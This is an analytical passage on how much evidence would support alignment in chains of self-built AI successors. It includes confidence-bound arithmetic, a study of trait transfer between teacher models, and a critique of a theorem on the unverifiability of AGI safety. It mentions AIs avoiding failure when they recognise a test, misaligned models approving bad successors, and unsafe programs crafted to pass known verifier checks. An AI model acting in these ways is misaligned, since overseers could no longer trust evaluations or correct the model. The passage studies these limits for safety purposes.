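Suppose developers ran a real chain and ten generations succeeded, with no hidden failures. If the failure rate per generation, ε, were 26%, ten successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, developers could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26%. At a rate just below that, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten generations would still be about 95%.

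In general, after N independent successes and no failures, the highest rate that the record leaves open is:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N this is about 3/N, so 100 successes rule out rates above about 3%, and 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%. The formula uses only the record. With the Beta(1, 99) estimate used earlier, the expected risk of the next step is 1% before the first trial and about 0.9% after ten successes, so almost all of that confidence comes from the starting assumption.

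The table shows how many successes, with no failures, would support the ε that a given chain requires.

| Planned chain | Total risk allowed | Largest ε | Clean trials needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 5% | 2.5% | 117 |
| 8 steps | 5% | 0.64% | 470 |
| 20 steps | 5% | 0.26% | 1,170 |
| 100 steps | 5% | 0.051% | 5,800 |
| 100 steps | 1% | 0.010% | 30,000 |

The number of trials needed is proportional to the length of the chain. To support a total risk of 5%, developers need about 58 trials without a failure for each planned step, which amounts to rehearsing the whole chain 58 times. For a total risk of 1%, they need about 298 rehearsals. A single failure would raise the 30,000 trials in the last row to about 47,000.

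One trial is a complete step, in which an AI builds and approves a successor and someone then finds out whether the successor has the right aims. Testing one model on 1,170 questions therefore counts as one trial. At the 2026 pace of about six smaller updates a year, 1,170 trials would take almost two centuries.

Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving teacher models by the same recipe, changing only the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, so the behaviour test could not distinguish them. But the share of their outputs that survived the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, which strongly affected whether the trait could pass on. Testing one of the eight more thoroughly could not have revealed this variation.

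Developers could run thousands of trials cheaply on small models. Vo and colleagues, for example, ran all their experiments on a single rented GPU. But such trials would support an estimate of ε for advanced AIs only if small and large models fail at the same rate, and the size effect that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that they do.

If the developers' checks catch only half of all failures, ten apparently clean generations rule out only failure rates above about 52%, and each row of the table needs twice as many trials. This bound also holds only if the ten generations are independent of each other and similar to the steps that follow. Successive models in one chain share data and methods, and the later steps would involve more capable AIs than any in the record.

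Laboratories face the same limits when they judge a single new model. If a company called the risk of misalignment "very low", it could mean 1% or 0.01%. Over 20 generations, the first gives a total risk of 18% and the second 0.2%. A number would remove the ambiguity, but with so few comparable models it would still be mostly judgement. It would also have to refer to the risk that the model would build a bad successor, which is different from the risk that it causes a catastrophe while people use it. The tests behind such a judgement can miss problems, and Anthropic's tests before release failed to reveal how severe some of its models' misalignment was.

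### Can safety certificates add up?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that proof does not remove the need for so many trials. He claims that even if every version of a self-modifying AI received a safety certificate, the certificates together would never guarantee that the AI stays safe.

His theorem treats an AI as a computer program and self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor. It assumes that:

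- Safety depends only on what a program does over an unlimited range of possible inputs. Some programs are safe, and a program that never produces any output is unsafe.
- The successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, not on how its code happens to be written.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and the program that never produces output remains unsafe after modification.

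Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs' behaviour has that property and others' doesn't. Keeping the same status under the rule is such a property.

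However, Gumbau Mezquita then draws a conclusion about programs already known to be safe, and the proof doesn't cover those. The proof compares a safe program that becomes unsafe with a program that never produces output and was unsafe all along. Someone who already knows the program is safe doesn't have to tell these two cases apart.

The gap appears in his own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The rule produces a successor that answers only when the input is 0, so every safe program has an unsafe successor. An algorithm that always predicts "the successor will be unsafe" is therefore right about every program known to be safe, although the paper concludes that no algorithm can do this.

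A weaker claim does hold. For some kinds of self-modification, knowing that the present version is safe is not enough to predict whether the next one will be. Suppose the rule instead makes the successor hang on any input for which the original program would output 0. A safe program then has a safe successor only if it never outputs 0, and no algorithm can determine this for every safe program.

It is still possible to get evidence about a particular system, because a question with no general method of solution can be easy in many individual cases. An AI building a successor could accept only a design that it can check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system if the permitted changes are restricted, though this would somewhat reduce the system's ability to improve. He also writes that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

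He also argues against supervision by other AIs. A supervisor able to judge a general AI must itself be a general AI, so its future reliability is just as hard to certify, and a supervisor for that supervisor would have the same problem. The theorem assumes that the supervisors keep modifying themselves. In a chain of generations, however, an AI could stop changing once it had approved its successor, and developers could store a copy of it. That would prevent it from becoming unreliable later, but its approval might already have been wrong.

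The paper's result about testing needs fewer assumptions. For any verifier that checks a limited set of cases and approves any program that gets them all right, there is a sequence of unsafe programs that all pass. Each program behaves well on the cases the verifier will check and badly on all the others.

This construction depends on knowing the tests in advance. If testers chose cases at random after the program was finished, a program that failed on 1% of cases would pass 300 tests only about 5% of the time. Random tests can't rule out a failure that is much rarer, one that appears only in conditions the testers didn't sample, or one that an AI avoids when it recognises a test. Testing can put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail in the conditions tested, but it can't show that the system will never fail.

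A chain with a fixed number of steps doesn't need a guarantee for all time, though. If 100 certificates each have at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, by the same rule as the Bonferroni correction. Supporting each certificate by trials alone would still take thousands of successes.
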